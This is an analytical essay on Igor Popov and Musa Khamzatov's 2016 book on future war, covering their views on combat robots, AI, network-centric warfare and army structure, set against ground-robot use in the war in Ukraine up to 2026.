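# Igor Popov and Musa Khamzatov on AI, autonomous systems and robots in future war

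## The authors, their book and the debate it joined

Igor Popov and Musa Khamzatov are retired Russian colonels who write about how war is changing and what Russia should do about it. Their 832-page book, *Voyna budushchego* ("War of the Future"), was published in Moscow in 2016. It covers subjects including cyber war, Clausewitz, territorial defence and the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and only a small part is about artificial intelligence. Popov and Khamzatov expect AI to change much of military work, but they doubt that armies will soon have much use for combat robots.

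Gudrun Persson (2017), in *The War of the Future*, a review essay for the NATO Defense College, sketches the careers of Popov and Khamzatov. Popov served in Ethiopia in 1977–78 and in Afghanistan in 1985, and worked for 28 years in psychological operations and research. He knows Chinese, has written a book on Russia and China, and for years ran websites about future war. Khamzatov started as a fighter pilot and then held command and staff posts, some of them in the General Staff. Military Review's *Fighting robots in future wars*, a rough English translation of a round table at which both men spoke in February 2016, adds that in 2010–2011 he was an assistant to the commander-in-chief of the Ground Forces, responsible for coordinating scientific and technical development. By the time of the round table, Popov was scientific director of EPOCHA, the independent expert centre that organised it.

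Popov came to the subject through history and psychology, and Khamzatov through aircraft and staff work. The difference shows in the book, and Persson remarks that it is sometimes easy enough to tell which of them wrote most of an essay.

### The book and its complaint

The book took three years, according to Eurasia Daily Monitor's October 2016 article *Russian Military Theorists Consider Future War*. The authors say that it is neither a textbook nor a traditional work of military theory, which seems fair. Its twenty chapters are essays on separate topics, with long extracts from other writers and far more pictures than Russian military theorists usually include. One essay is about the meaning of "victory", another is about gender in asymmetric conflicts, and a third, 27 pages long, is about the American campaign in Iraq.

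An appendix of almost 170 pages, about a fifth of the book, reproduces round tables that the authors had organised at the newspaper *Nezavisimoye Voyennoye Obozreniye* ("Independent Military Review"). Participants in the April 2013 round table on Syria included Yuri Baluyevsky, a former chief of the General Staff, and Igor Girkin, who a year later was leading armed separatists in eastern Ukraine. Other round tables dealt with hybrid war, cyberspace and military robotics. The authors wrote for career officers of the General Staff, but according to Eurasia Daily Monitor the style would also suit a wider public, and Persson thinks popularisation was a large part of the book's purpose.

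Popov and Khamzatov argue throughout the book that military organisations are conservative by nature and that the Russian one is unusually closed to outsiders. Their favourite example of what an outsider can contribute is Ivan Blokh, who published six volumes on war in 1898. He had no military education, but they think he understood the essence of war better than the professionals. They hold up the United States as the model because sergeants there discuss strategy along with generals, and biologists, journalists and economists are heard too. They complain that bureaucrats have made Russian conferences a dreary duty. In one essay, they blame the decline of military elites across the former Soviet Union partly on a habit of treating war as a manufacturing process when it is a social and political phenomenon.

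Their complaint should be discounted somewhat, because they were not really outsiders. Khamzatov had worked for the head of the Ground Forces, and former chiefs and deputy chiefs of the General Staff attended their round tables. The book also stays close to official opinion. Persson sees the authors as caught between moving the debate forward and fitting the current "narrative" closely enough to be relevant in it. For instance, they want a military doctrine "defensive in form, but offensive" in content, and Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the General Staff, was saying much the same in September 2016. Like the military leadership, they count the Soviet collapse among the "colour revolutions", the popular uprisings that Moscow blames on Western sponsors.

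Foreign scholars took the book seriously. Wawrzeniuk and Göransson (2021), two historians of war at the Swedish Defence University, chose it as the only book in their survey *Visions of Future Warfare in Russian Military Publications*, which otherwise covered three journals. They wrote that it "holds an important position in Russian military discussions", but they decline to say whether such writing affects policy. Eurasia Daily Monitor went further, treating the book as evidence that Russia's top commanders had a practical interest in these questions. The Swedish historians' caution seems wiser, because the round tables prove that Popov and Khamzatov had access to senior people, but not that they influenced them.

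The reviewers also found gaps. Persson notes that the authors demand a doctrine based on national interests but never say what Russia's interests are. The authors also write little about strategic deterrence and leave out Andrei Kokoshin, who had argued for years that Russia relied too much on nuclear weapons.

### Traditionalists and technologists

Scholars often describe Russian strategic thought as a dispute between two schools. Technologists hold that modern weapons and communications decide wars, so an army that falls behind in them will lose. Traditionalists put the qualities of the soldier first, warn against expecting too much of high technology, and see themselves as heirs of Clausewitz and of Alexander Svechin, the Soviet strategist whom Popov and Khamzatov call "the Russian Clausewitz". Persson uses this division but warns that it oversimplifies, because the schools often overlap.

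The traditionalist most often mentioned is General Makhmut Gareev, a Second World War veteran and for many years the president of Russia's Academy of Military Sciences. In a 2005 article he attacked several fashionable labels: "sixth-generation" warfare (war at long range with precision weapons), asymmetrical war, war without contact on a battlefield, and system-network war, a term that Popov and Khamzatov would later adopt. He argued that any study of future war has to start from a study of past wars, and that theorists who begin with a new label have skipped that work.

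Gareev was interested in machines. According to the publisher's description of his book *If War Comes Tomorrow?*, he concentrates on the impact of new technologies and asks whether they have broken the old link between war and politics. His objection to the vocabulary, in a 2005 article, was not a judgment of *Voyna budushchego*, which came out eleven years later.

Stepan Tyushkevich, a professor of military history and another veteran of that war, took the other side. He spoke of a "crisis of military thought" and wanted the foundations of the war sciences to become a separate discipline. Gareev answered that this would be a "mega theory", and that the field consisted only of the theory of the art of war, including military history. But both men agreed that Russian military thought needed a higher scientific standard.

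Persson places Popov and Khamzatov partly with the traditionalists, for what they write on Svechin and Clausewitz, and partly with the technologists, for their chapters on robotics, system-network war and sixth-generation war. There is plenty to support this. They count at least 27 definitions of war in Clausewitz and criticise commentators who know only the one about politics by other means. Each school could also agree with part of their claim that the experience of 1941–45 will stay relevant to Russian officers while future wars demand fundamentally different approaches.

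She sorts by topic, though, which is misleading for robots. In their chapter on military robotics, Popov and Khamzatov conclude that human soldiers will remain superior for the foreseeable future. Gareev's side could have accepted that conclusion, even though the topic makes the chapter look like a technologist's.

### What counts as a robot

People who argue about combat robots often mean different kinds of machine. At the February 2016 round table, Colonel General Alexander Postnikov, a former deputy chief of the General Staff, asked the army to sort its equipment into remotely controlled, semi-autonomous and autonomous systems.

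A person steers a remotely controlled machine the whole time, by wire or radio, as with the Soviet "teletanks" of the 1930s. A semi-autonomous machine does some tasks alone, such as tracking a target, and leaves the rest to a person. Postnikov dated these to the 1970s, when computerised control spread through air defence, aviation and the navy, and he thought some of the resulting systems already deserved to be called autonomous. An autonomous machine carries out a whole task without a person. His example was Buran, the Soviet space shuttle, which flew into space in 1988 with nobody aboard and landed like an aeroplane.

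Buran also shows that a machine can be autonomous without being especially clever. Timothy Thomas (2021), in *Russian Robotics*, a survey for the US Army, reports a Russian classification from 2019. It distinguishes programmed machines, which follow strict instructions written beforehand, from adaptive ones, which adjust themselves using a stock of known situations. Intelligent machines rank above both and organise their own actions in real combat while the human mostly looks on. Buran flew a planned route with no enemy about, so it would probably sit near the bottom of that scale.

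The Russian Defence Ministry's dictionary, as quoted at the round table, defines a combat robot as a device with human-like behaviour that performs human functions in combat "partially or completely". It recognises three generations of robots, the first of which is remotely controlled. Popov wanted a much stricter definition. He counted a system as a robot only if it had artificial intelligence and a high or full degree of independence from people, and considered everything else at best an automated or remotely controlled device. He said that people using loose definitions were already claiming hundreds of thousands of robots, while only a handful met his definition. He feared that officials who heard the larger number would form false ideas of what they were buying.

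Khamzatov agreed that the machines needed better names, and he denied that "smart" missiles and self-targeting munitions were robots. He was less strict in practice, calling ground vehicles "combat robots" while pointing out that nearly all of them were remotely controlled.

Ten years later the confusion remains. In October 2026 Yunus-bek Yevkurov, a deputy defence minister, announced that "robotised" armoured vehicles able to move, aim and hit targets with no one inside had passed trials during the Center-2026 exercise. The military expert in Российская газета's *Не замена, а инструмент* ("Not a replacement but a tool", 2026) explained that Yevkurov meant tanks and infantry vehicles steered remotely by an operator. Such vehicles are first-generation combat robots under the ministry's dictionary definition, but not robots under Popov's rule.

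### Network-centric warfare

The reader also needs to understand network-centric warfare, in which sensors, commanders and weapons share data over one network. Suppose a drone finds an enemy gun. Without such a network, the drone's operator reports to a headquarters, which informs the artillery's headquarters, which sends an order to a battery, and by then the gun may have moved. On a shared network, the battery can receive the gun's position almost as soon as the drone finds it, and a commander only has to decide whether to fire. This shortens the army's command cycle, the time it takes to see a situation, decide and act.

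The two armies in this example have the same weapons and differ only in the links between them, which is why enthusiasts for networks tend to care less about any single machine. One recent enthusiast is Alexei Chadaev, who heads the Russian research and production centre Ushkuynik. In an interview reported by Теляшев (2026), in *Эксперт назвал оружие будущего, но это не дроны* ("An expert has named the weapon of the future, but it isn't drones"), he predicted that communications would be the main weapon of 2030, because an army's ability to keep data flowing to its drones matters more than how many it has.

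Popov and Khamzatov adapted the American idea into their own concept of system-network war, which they extend to territorial defence and the structure of the armed forces. Eurasia Daily Monitor found two weaknesses in their treatment. They distinguish owning a network from conducting networked operations but say little about how to conduct them. They also hardly consider what happens when both sides have networks, which is a serious omission in a book about future war.

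### Where their views on AI are written down

Two texts from 2016 contain nearly everything on artificial intelligence that can be credited to Popov and Khamzatov. The first is a round table on combat robots, held at the offices of *Nezavisimoye Voyennoye Obozreniye* in early February and, according to Thomas, printed on 4 March. The second is their book, especially pages 602–608.

The evidence for what those seven pages say is a single paragraph by Wawrzeniuk and Göransson, who paraphrase and do not quote, so Popov and Khamzatov's exact wording on AI is missing from the English-language discussion of their book. The two scholars also write "automated" where the book proposes infantry helicopters that are *robotizirovannye*, literally "robotised". When their summary mentions "automated systems equipped with artificial intelligence", it is therefore hard to know what level of autonomy Popov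 and Khamzatov meant. Popov himself complained about this confusion.

The book appears to have no revised edition, and neither man appears to have discussed AI again in a later article or interview. Wawrzeniuk, Göransson and Thomas, all writing in 2021, still relied on the 2016 texts. Unless later Russian sources are found, both men's recorded views predate the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and most of what is now called AI.

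It is not always clear who said what at the round table. Thomas credits the strict definition of a robot to "one group of authors", though the words are Popov's. He also attributes a forecast of autonomous humanoid robots in the 2020s and 2030s only to the round table. Postnikov made that forecast, and Popov, who spoke just before him, had said that line units probably did not need androids. In the English version, a long passage on the robots Russia needs, including the account of the three generations, follows Khamzatov's remarks without naming a speaker. The passage may be his or someone else's, so it is safer not to credit it to him. It also quotes a Colonel Popov on reducing casualties, but this is Sergei Popov, then head of the Defence Ministry's robotics testing centre, not Igor Popov.

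Even the joint book may not represent both authors' views equally. Its case against combat robots, as Wawrzeniuk and Göransson summarise it, is based on their price and on what they could achieve, with an exception for contaminated ground. Popov made the same argument at the round table, including the exception. Khamzatov's speech there had a different tone, and he said that robots were advancing "literally and figuratively". Popov probably drafted the book's pages on combat robots, although Khamzatov also put his name to them.

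## Whether robots can replace soldiers

Popov told the February 2016 round table that an army equipped with robots would have "undeniable" superiority, and that a country which fell behind now might later find the gap disastrous. But he was skeptical of the humanoid soldier of popular imagination, and of boastful announcements that Russian robotics had no equal.

### Popov's case against the android

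His argument starts from a strict definition of a robot, under which hardly any existed in 2016. He accepted that a good team of engineers could build an android, but he asked, in Military Review's unsigned translation, how long that would take and what hundreds or thousands of them would cost.

The case against replacing soldiers with robots rests mostly on the rule that a weapon must not cost more than its target. Popov thought that the commander of a robot brigade would hardly dare to send his androids into a frontal attack on fortified positions, the use people imagine for them. He concluded that line units probably did not need androids, which would be expensive and very difficult to make. He could hardly think of a situation in which one would do better than a professional soldier, except perhaps on radioactive ground. In his view, tactical commanders needed more modest equipment, such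 as engineering vehicles and remotely controlled or automated systems for reconnaissance and observation.

Popov believed that civilian business leads in robotics because its problems are easier. A robot arm in a car factory works in surroundings that engineers have arranged for it, while even a primitive remotely controlled army vehicle has to cope with rough country and an enemy. He also wanted everything in a military robot, "from a bolt to a chip", to be made in Russia, and thought that a breakthrough would also need advances in materials, nanotechnology, bionics and brain research. Yet he wanted defence companies to lead Russian robotics, since they had the resources and the skills. This is in tension with his view of civilian business, as he partly conceded when he predicted more demand in the near future for civilian and dual-use robots than for combat ones.

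### Khamzatov's comparison with early aircraft

Khamzatov, speaking at the same table, thought the question of whether armies should have combat robots was settled. He compared the robotics of 2016 with aviation a century earlier. Before the First World War, most scientists and engineers knew nothing about flight, and enthusiasts made progress by trial and error. Even aircraft designers could not imagine that within a couple of years of war, factories would be producing tens of thousands of aeroplanes. Aviation grew rapidly once war created demand and governments gave it priority.

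He thought robotics was near the same point. Conventional weapons, especially heavy ones, were getting smarter while computing power was getting cheaper, and together these trends had opened an "era of robotic armies". Designers were already working so fast that a model could be obsolete before mass production began, so an army that bought it would have new equipment that was out of date.

The Soviet "teletank" is a less encouraging precedent. According to Российская газета, the Red Army had two battalions of these radio-controlled tanks when Germany invaded in 1941. Their operators had no picture of what was happening around the machine and had to stay within about a kilometre of it. The war created demand for tanks, but the army removed the radio equipment and sent the vehicles to the front as ordinary tanks. Demand alone is therefore not enough, and Khamzatov's comparison works only if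 the technology of 2016 was more like the aeroplane of 1914 than the teletank of 1941.

Khamzatov was about as harsh as Popov on existing machines, and he was frank about how unready ground robots were. Air has much the same physical properties in every direction, so an aircraft's software deals with a fairly simple environment. A ground vehicle has to cross slopes, rivers, ditches and obstacles while avoiding mines and enemy fire. Its driver faces many important unknowns, some of which change by the second. For this reason nearly all ground combat robots were remotely controlled, and Khamzatov thought they were useful only in extremely limited conditions. Preparing, transporting and maintaining them might cost far more than their results were worth.

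To do better, a robot would need software for a whole operation, which he divided into ten stages:

1. receiving the mission
2. collecting information
3. planning
4. taking up a starting position
5. continuously assessing the tactical situation
6. fighting
7. cooperating with other forces
8. leaving the battle
9. recovering
10. redeploying

Only one of the ten is fighting, so a machine that shoots well but cannot plan its approach or get away afterwards still needs people for most of the job. Khamzatov also called for common standards for programming, data processing and data exchange, because robots from different manufacturers cannot fight together without exchanging information.

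### The joint forecast and the difference behind it

The book's position is closer to Popov's. In Wawrzeniuk and Göransson's summary, Popov and Khamzatov expect artificial intelligence to bring autonomous and semi-autonomous platforms for supply, maintenance and similar work "within the coming decades". They also expect other land and air systems to handle reconnaissance, and missiles to rely on automated systems with AI, but they think soldiers will remain superior to combat robots for the foreseeable future. In the short term, they expect automated systems to manage only tasks in a specific tactical setting, though people and robots may work together better later. These time frames are so loose that the forecast would be hard to prove wrong.

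Popov asked whether the army needed an android and judged it mainly by price, while Khamzatov asked how the army should prepare for machines that he was sure were coming. Khamzatov saw obstacles in software, military theory and standards. According to the subtitle of the printed Russian original, as Thomas cites it, Russian experts predicted "an explosive increase" in battlefield robots. That fits Khamzatov's speech, but Popov had said that it was too early to speak of achievements that could revolutionise warfare.

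Popov and Khamzatov could both be right if Popov meant humanoid robots in the near term and Khamzatov meant vehicles in the longer term. But Popov would have advised a defence minister to buy reconnaissance and engineering machines and be patient about the rest, whereas Khamzatov wanted work on theory and algorithms to start at once.

### Ground robots in Ukraine

The war has mostly borne out Khamzatov on growth. In *Російські наземні роботизовані комплекси (НРК) у війні Росії проти України* ("Russian ground robotic systems in Russia's war against Ukraine"), the Ukrainian think tank StateWatch (2026) found only isolated experiments with Russian ground robots in 2023. By April 2026 it had identified 32 models, and at least 20 types had been in combat. Ukraine's ground robots completed a record 31,398 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January, according to Farrell (2026), in *Ukraine's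 ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*. Almost every Ukrainian brigade now has a company or battalion of them. According to Charter97's *Украина в четыре раза увеличила число миссий наземных роботов на фронте* ("Ukraine has quadrupled its ground-robot missions at the front", 2026), a translation of an Ars Technica report, Ukraine's procurement agency had ordered more than 22,000 by July, twice as many as in all of 2025, and the target for the year is 50,000.

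The mission count includes only successful missions. Units earn points for each one they log and can spend the points on equipment, so they have a reason to report every success. I still expect a fourfold rise to reflect mostly real growth.

Ukraine's ground robots do tasks close to the ones in the book. The vast majority of their missions are simple supply runs, and the rest include evacuating wounded, laying and clearing mines, reconnaissance, launching drones and direct attacks. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Complete 112,000 Logistics and Evacuation Missions in 2026* shows that much of the work is carrying supplies and people.

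Both sides watch and attack a strip 10–15 kilometres deep with small aerial drones, many of them FPV ("first-person view") models that an operator flies through an onboard camera, so ordinary vehicles can no longer safely supply the front or collect the wounded. Popov had accepted that androids could be useful on contaminated ground, where people cannot safely go. Drones have made a great deal of ground similarly unsafe, but the machines now working there are mostly small carriers, not androids.

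How far robots have replaced people varies along the supply route. Российская газета reports that robots do up to 90% of supply tasks in some sectors, and StateWatch gives about the same share for Ukrainian deliveries to the Pokrovsk front. But StateWatch also estimates that ground robots account for roughly 0.2% of logistics as a whole. The figures are compatible because robots cover the last few dangerous kilometres and trucks do the rest.

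Operators still steer nearly all of these machines. StateWatch says current Russian ground robots are remotely controlled by an operator fairly close by, and blames weak autonomy for the absence of a real "war of robots". Some newer machines can drive back or continue along a preset route if they lose the signal. That covers a small part of Khamzatov's ten stages, and people still do the planning and most of the judging. Ukraine's published total of 22,000 missions does not separate steered runs from autonomous ones, and very few of them may have involved robots by Popov's definition.

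Khamzatov was also right that ground machines would lag behind aircraft. StateWatch compares hundreds of Russian ground robots a year with tens of thousands of aerial drones, though the gap is more believable than either number. Andrei Belousov, Russia's defence minister, said troops received several hundred ground robots in 2024 and would get about ten times as many in 2025. Ukraine says it hit more than 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026 (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*). This is doubtful too, since the Ukrainian General Staff's separate count for the whole period since 2022 was only 3,213 on 23 November.

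Khamzatov gave some of these causes, such as tracks clogging and breaking on bad ground. He said less about two others that now matter a great deal. Jamming can cut the radio link, and most ground robots have no armour, which makes them easy targets for FPV drones.

Armed robots have had mixed results. RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (April 2026) discussed a successful attack but told readers not to worry about "real-life Terminators just yet". In November, Russian sources reported an assault by 28 armed robots near Lyman. Defense Express' *russian Sources Report Large-Scale Ukrainian Ground Robotic Assault Near Lyman* lists grenade launchers, anti-tank weapons and explosive charges among their equipment. According to Axe's *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (2026), no soldiers went with them, and Russian drones defeated the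 attack. Axe thinks the defeat will not matter much, because Ukraine is producing so many of these machines that a later attack of the same size could succeed.

This was very nearly the frontal attack Popov thought no commander would dare to order. He was imagining expensive androids, whereas the Ukrainians presumably had machines they were willing to lose.

Holding a position is also harder than taking it, and Robert Tollast, a land warfare expert quoted in RUSI's *'Robots don't bleed'*, expects ground robots to struggle to hold territory, much as tanks do without infantry. Even the ambitious version of Ukraine's plans, in ForUA's *Україна хоче замінити третину піхоти роботами* ("Ukraine wants to replace a third of its infantry with robots", 2026), would give robots up to a third of the infantry's functions on the line of contact. People are still fighting and dying in large numbers. Ukraine's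 Defence Ministry put Russian losses in November 2026 at 68,000, the highest monthly figure of the full-scale war.

The book was right that armies would still need soldiers, but whether the soldier is "superior" has turned out to be a poor test of whether to use a robot. Commanders send tracked carriers to take ammunition to trenches, even though a soldier could do it more cleverly, because nobody dies when a carrier is lost.

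### The cost rule at 2026 prices

StateWatch's prices show why Popov's rule is useful. The Uran-9, an armed robot vehicle from before the full-scale war, cost millions of dollars. The chassis of the Kurier, now the most common Russian ground robot at the front, costs about a million roubles, or $11,000. The larger Impuls costs 25 million roubles, or about $275,000 at the same exchange rate, with a full set of weapons and jamming equipment.

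Suppose a defender needs ten small attack drones to destroy one machine. Together, the drones cost less than a bare Kurier if each costs less than $1,100. The limit per drone rises to $27,500 against the Impuls and $100,000 against a robot or crewed armoured vehicle worth $1 million, so more kinds of drone are worth using against more expensive machines.

Popov's rule needs a correction for attacks that may fail. A weapon that is used up in the attack is worth sending if it costs less than the target's value multiplied by the chance of destroying it. Against a $1 million vehicle, an $11,000 Kurier (not counting its explosives) needs a chance of about 1.1% and a $275,000 Impuls needs 27.5%, so either robot could fail in most attacks and still satisfy the rule.

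The rule does not apply to most missions in Ukraine, however, because a supply robot has no target. It makes more sense to compare the robot with the people and vehicles that would otherwise make the trip. StateWatch warns that a robot may last only a few sorties. If a Kurier survives five, the chassis costs $2,200 a trip, a modest price for keeping a driver out of the strip.

Humanoids are getting closer to these prices, at least in estimates. Российская газета reports that Mikhail Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister from January to July 2026, estimates that one would cost $40,000–70,000, or $10,000–20,000 in mass production. The bottom of that range is about the price of a Kurier chassis. At that price, Popov's objection to the cost would be much weaker, but he also doubted that an android would do anything better than a soldier. Fedorov would first give it modest jobs: launching drones,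 reloading a machine gun and changing the batteries in sensors.

### Who builds the robots, and from what

Popov was right about the role of civilian business in developing military robots, but he was wrong about who should lead the work. The defence establishment developed the Uran-9. During trials in Syria it lost contact with its operator 19 times and could not fire on the move, and StateWatch says nobody has seen it on the front line in Ukraine. Engineers from Buryatia developed the Kurier with help from military bloggers, and the owner of the company that makes it also runs an LED advertising firm.

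His demand for domestic parts has fared worse. Russia gets about 90% of its electronics from China, according to StateWatch, and its ground robots depend on Chinese motors, lithium batteries, cameras, optical fibre and chips. The Kurier's manufacturer has imported Chinese motors. In internal documents, the Russian army praises the stable control link that some robots get through Starlink, an American satellite service. Russia has evidently built robots in quantity without making all the parts itself, so domestic parts were not a precondition. But foreign suppliers can disrupt that production, which is a good reason for Popov's demand.

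Software updates can partly address Khamzatov's worry that models go out of date before mass production. Dmitry Kuzyakin, a Russian drone designer, counts the ability to update firmware among the causes of the drone revolution, according to Lenta.ru's article *В России нашли замену пехоте* ("Russia has found a replacement for infantry", 2026). An update can add new functions to an old machine, but not armour or a bigger battery.

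### The argument over humanoid infantry

Russian specialists were still arguing about androids in November 2026. Vladislav Lobaev, founder of the weapons maker Lobaev Arms, told the news agency TASS that humanoids and robot dogs would replace infantry, and that such armies would begin to appear in 2030. He said that prototypes already had the coordination of professional gymnasts, crossed rough ground easily and handled weapons fairly quickly. According to Lenta.ru, he put the price at $20,000–50,000 and expected it to fall by a factor of two or three within two years.

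Lobaev, who has a commercial interest in such a future, says that an android is already cheaper than a human being, whom somebody has to bear, raise and train. He is comparing the cost of the weapon with that of the soldier it replaces, whereas Popov compares it with the cost of the target. Lobaev's comparison also assumes that the android can do the soldier's job, which is disputed, and good balance in a prototype is weak evidence that it can.

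Another military expert, Yuri Knutov, went further in AiF's *Эксперт Кнутов: андроиды с ИИ заменят солдат на поле боя в ближайшее время* ("Expert Knutov: androids with AI will soon replace soldiers on the battlefield", 2026), claiming that the United States already has androids that fight as well as special forces. This is hard to believe, because the armed robots reported from Ukraine are still mostly remotely controlled vehicles. Vasily Burenok's *Роботизация поля боя* ("Robotisation of the battlefield", 2025) is more restrained. It recommends robotising ground weapons, which does not require humanoids, because existing weapons have not been effective enough in recent fighting.

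In Govorit Moskva's *Военный аналитик констатировал невозможность применения автономных роботов на поле боя* ("Military analyst finds autonomous robots impossible to use on the battlefield", 2026), Andrei Frolov, an associate professor at Moscow's Higher School of Economics, said that only the lack of adequate batteries was preventing battles between autonomous robots. He recalled that Soviet engineers had worked on a mobile nuclear power station for the army in the 1960s and 1970s, and he expects a revolution in warfare if someone invents a nuclear battery that runs for decades.

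Frolov has identified a real weakness, since StateWatch also lists short range from small batteries among the faults of Russian ground robots. But he probably sets the battery requirement too high. A robot that drives a few kilometres, does its job and returns to recharge does not need power for decades, and Ukraine's robots completed more than 30,000 missions in a month with existing batteries. Poor batteries would be a much greater problem for Lobaev's infantry, which would have to stay in a trench for days.

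## Faster command and a different kind of army

Popov and Khamzatov expected much more from networks than from combat robots. They predicted that linking weapons together would make each one more useful, and they outlined the kind of army that could take advantage of such links.

Popov and Khamzatov also treat the local population as a key battleground in what they call system-network war, according to Eurasia Daily Monitor. Some other Russian analysts also use the word "network" for opposition groups that a foreign government secretly funds in order to control a territory without force. This broader meaning, which covers people as well as radios, helps explain why Popov and Khamzatov move so easily from linked weapons to psychology.

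### From information to knowledge

According to Wawrzeniuk and Göransson, Popov and Khamzatov expect networks to change armies in two steps. First, weapons join a network, which shortens the command cycle and improves each weapon's firepower and manoeuvrability. Connecting a gun to a network does not make its shells more powerful, so the gain presumably comes from aiming at the right place sooner and leaving before the enemy fires back. Second, armies eventually combine fighting units, reconnaissance, command, navigation, supply and maintenance in "systems of systems" that can move and regroup unnoticed.

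The second step is knowledge-centric war, in which the network passes on knowledge instead of information. Suppose a drone spots three vehicles at a crossroads. That is information, and a soldier who receives it will probably open fire. But the battalion may want to let them pass and hit the supply trucks behind them, and a soldier who knows this will wait. Traditionally, only commanders have had this wider picture. If individual soldiers had it too, they could act sensibly without waiting for orders, so Popov and Khamzatov conclude that command could be decentralised.

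But people can absorb only so much information. Popov's long chapter on future wars in *Некоторые аспекты анализа военно-политической обстановки* ("Some Aspects of the Analysis of the Military-Political Situation"), a 2014 volume from the Moscow university MGIMO, had summarised American predictions that information overload would be a huge problem for commanders. (The contents page credits the chapter to Popov alone, though Khamzatov is among the volume's listed authors.) A rifleman under fire has even less time to read than a staff officer, so somebody has to filter the information for him, and whoever designs the filter controls much of what he knows.

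### Who decides

Other Russian authors expected the same technology to have the opposite effect. Vyacheslav Zimonin, a professor of military history, wrote in 2018 that future wars would offer more opportunities for strategic command, so that centralised command of the whole war would replace command at unit level. Lieutenant Colonel Nikolay Gerasimov (not the chief of the General Staff) and the philosopher Yelena Shakirova had gone further in 2017, claiming that the United States meant to run its army, intelligence services, diplomacy, mass media and mercenaries through a single network. Their claim greatly exaggerates the US government's control over American media.

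Zimonin's view is harder to dismiss, because a link that lets a sergeant see the battalion's map also lets a general watch the sergeant. Either of them could then make the decision, and which one does depends largely on how far generals trust their subordinates. Popov and Khamzatov themselves complain that the Russian military is unusually closed and conservative, which is a reason to expect Zimonin's outcome in Russia.

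The war in Ukraine has settled only part of this. In January 2026, Ruslan Pukhov, who directs the Moscow think tank CAST, and Yuri Baluyevsky, the former chief of the General Staff who took part in the 2013 round table on Syria, published *The Digital War Is the New Reality*. They described Starlink as the first fast, reasonably secure network available to troops at every level, and they expect every soldier on the ground to have a direct internet connection.

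They also cite a Ukrainian account of new Russian infantry tactics, in which groups of two to four men creep past the enemy's positions to find drone operators and mortar crews. Such small groups deep behind the line probably have to make many decisions themselves. But Pukhov and Baluyevsky stress that the same network permits control at any distance, so a pair of soldiers with a live link may be following directions from headquarters. Lower-level soldiers are clearly better connected, but there is much less evidence that they have more authority.

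### Swarming, and an enemy with its own network

Popov and Khamzatov took the idea of "swarming" from two American analysts, John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt. A swarming force spreads its units over a large area, brings them together to strike, and scatters them again before the enemy can respond. The units offer few good targets while they are dispersed. Popov and Khamzatov imagine units changing form as needed while commanders coordinate them strategically in real time. This is less decentralised than one would expect from their idea of knowledge-centric war, because someone still has to decide when and where the units converge.

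Popov and Khamzatov were right that forces would disperse. Pukhov and Baluyevsky report a very low density of forces at the front, because drones and precision weapons can quickly find and hit any larger group. But they also think these weapons have made it impossible to move and concentrate forces secretly, and they expect the same to become true even well behind the front. That is a serious problem for a theory in which units gather to strike, and it contradicts Popov and Khamzatov's prediction that whole systems would regroup unnoticed.

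In his 2014 chapter, Popov summarises a 1989 article by William Lind and four American officers, who warned that massing men and firepower might become a disadvantage because it would give the enemy an excellent target.

Swarming has worked better as a way of using drones. Operators in different places can send drones against one target without leaving their shelters. Pukhov and Baluyevsky expect the next step to be groups of drones controlled by a single operator.

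Popov and Khamzatov discuss three kinds of opponent: high-technology armed forces, traditional twentieth-century-style armies, and irregular armed groups. Eurasia Daily Monitor noticed a gap in their coverage of war between two networked armies, the case in which gathering troops is most dangerous.

Suppose an artillery battery needs ten minutes to fire and move away. An enemy with a thirty-minute command cycle will shell an empty field, while one with a five-minute cycle will hit the battery. If only one side cuts its cycle to five minutes, it has a large advantage. If both do, neither gains much over the other, but staying in one place or forming a group becomes dangerous for everyone.

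Ukraine looks a lot like the second case. Pukhov and Baluyevsky describe a "total extermination zone" that may come to reach dozens of kilometres behind the front, and supply problems that Soviet strategists ignored. Both sides can strike faster, yet their infantry often advances very slowly, which the 2016 book gave readers little reason to expect.

### The army they wanted

Popov and Khamzatov wanted forces for "all kinds of conflicts". They thought a large conventional attack on Russia "from ocean to ocean" was unlikely, but only because Russia could deter one. They would so keep the strategic nuclear weapons and the traditional service branches. Most regular troops would show strength to stop conflicts from turning violent.

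An elite core drawn from airborne troops, special forces, marines and semi-regular units would do the fighting in new-type wars. A typical unit would have a company of combat troops plus specialists in cyber, information and psychological operations. Popov and Khamzatov also wanted civilian experts, such as historians, economists, anthropologists and physicists, and insisted on including women. They argued that the overwhelming firepower of traditional forces could be ineffective against a mobile, irregular enemy, so these units would rely on speed, surprise and "pinpricks".

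The principles behind this were flexibility, modularity and versatility, which Eurasia Daily Monitor considered "hardly new". Modularity means a commander can assemble a force from ready-made parts, for instance by adding a cyber team for one mission and engineers for the next.

This part of the plan has aged quite well. Pukhov and Baluyevsky also want a unified, multifunctional army without rigid branches. Theirs would combine assault units, unmanned systems and counter-drone weapons, and squads would control some of the firepower. They write that "the time of big battalions has passed", and Popov and Khamzatov would probably have agreed.

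The case for an elite core is harder to defend. Russia started what became a long conventional war, and a few highly trained units cannot hold such a long front or replace heavy losses quickly. Popov and Khamzatov warned that the danger of large wars remained, but they designed their most original formations for a different enemy. The anthropologists in those formations would be of limited use in trench warfare under drone attack.

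### The infantry helicopter

Their most unusual proposal is a standard "robotised" infantry helicopter with two crew, two gunners and six soldiers. Only in cities would it replace infantry fighting vehicles (armoured carriers that take soldiers into battle and support them with a gun). Light transport platforms and automated ground and air systems would accompany it.

The reasoning is understandable, since land weapons have limited effect in a city and a helicopter can fly over the rubble and mines that can block the streets. But the design is rather wasteful. Despite the robotics, four of the ten people aboard would be there to fly the machine or fire its guns, whereas the Soviet-designed BMP-2 carries seven soldiers with a crew of three.

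Popov's own account of city fighting also counts against the idea. In his 2014 chapter he wrote that tanks without infantry are likely to be lost in street fighting, and that infantry may be ineffective without the tanks' fire and armour. He warned that danger comes from above and below at all hours. A helicopter close to the rooftops would face all these dangers with much less protection than a tank.

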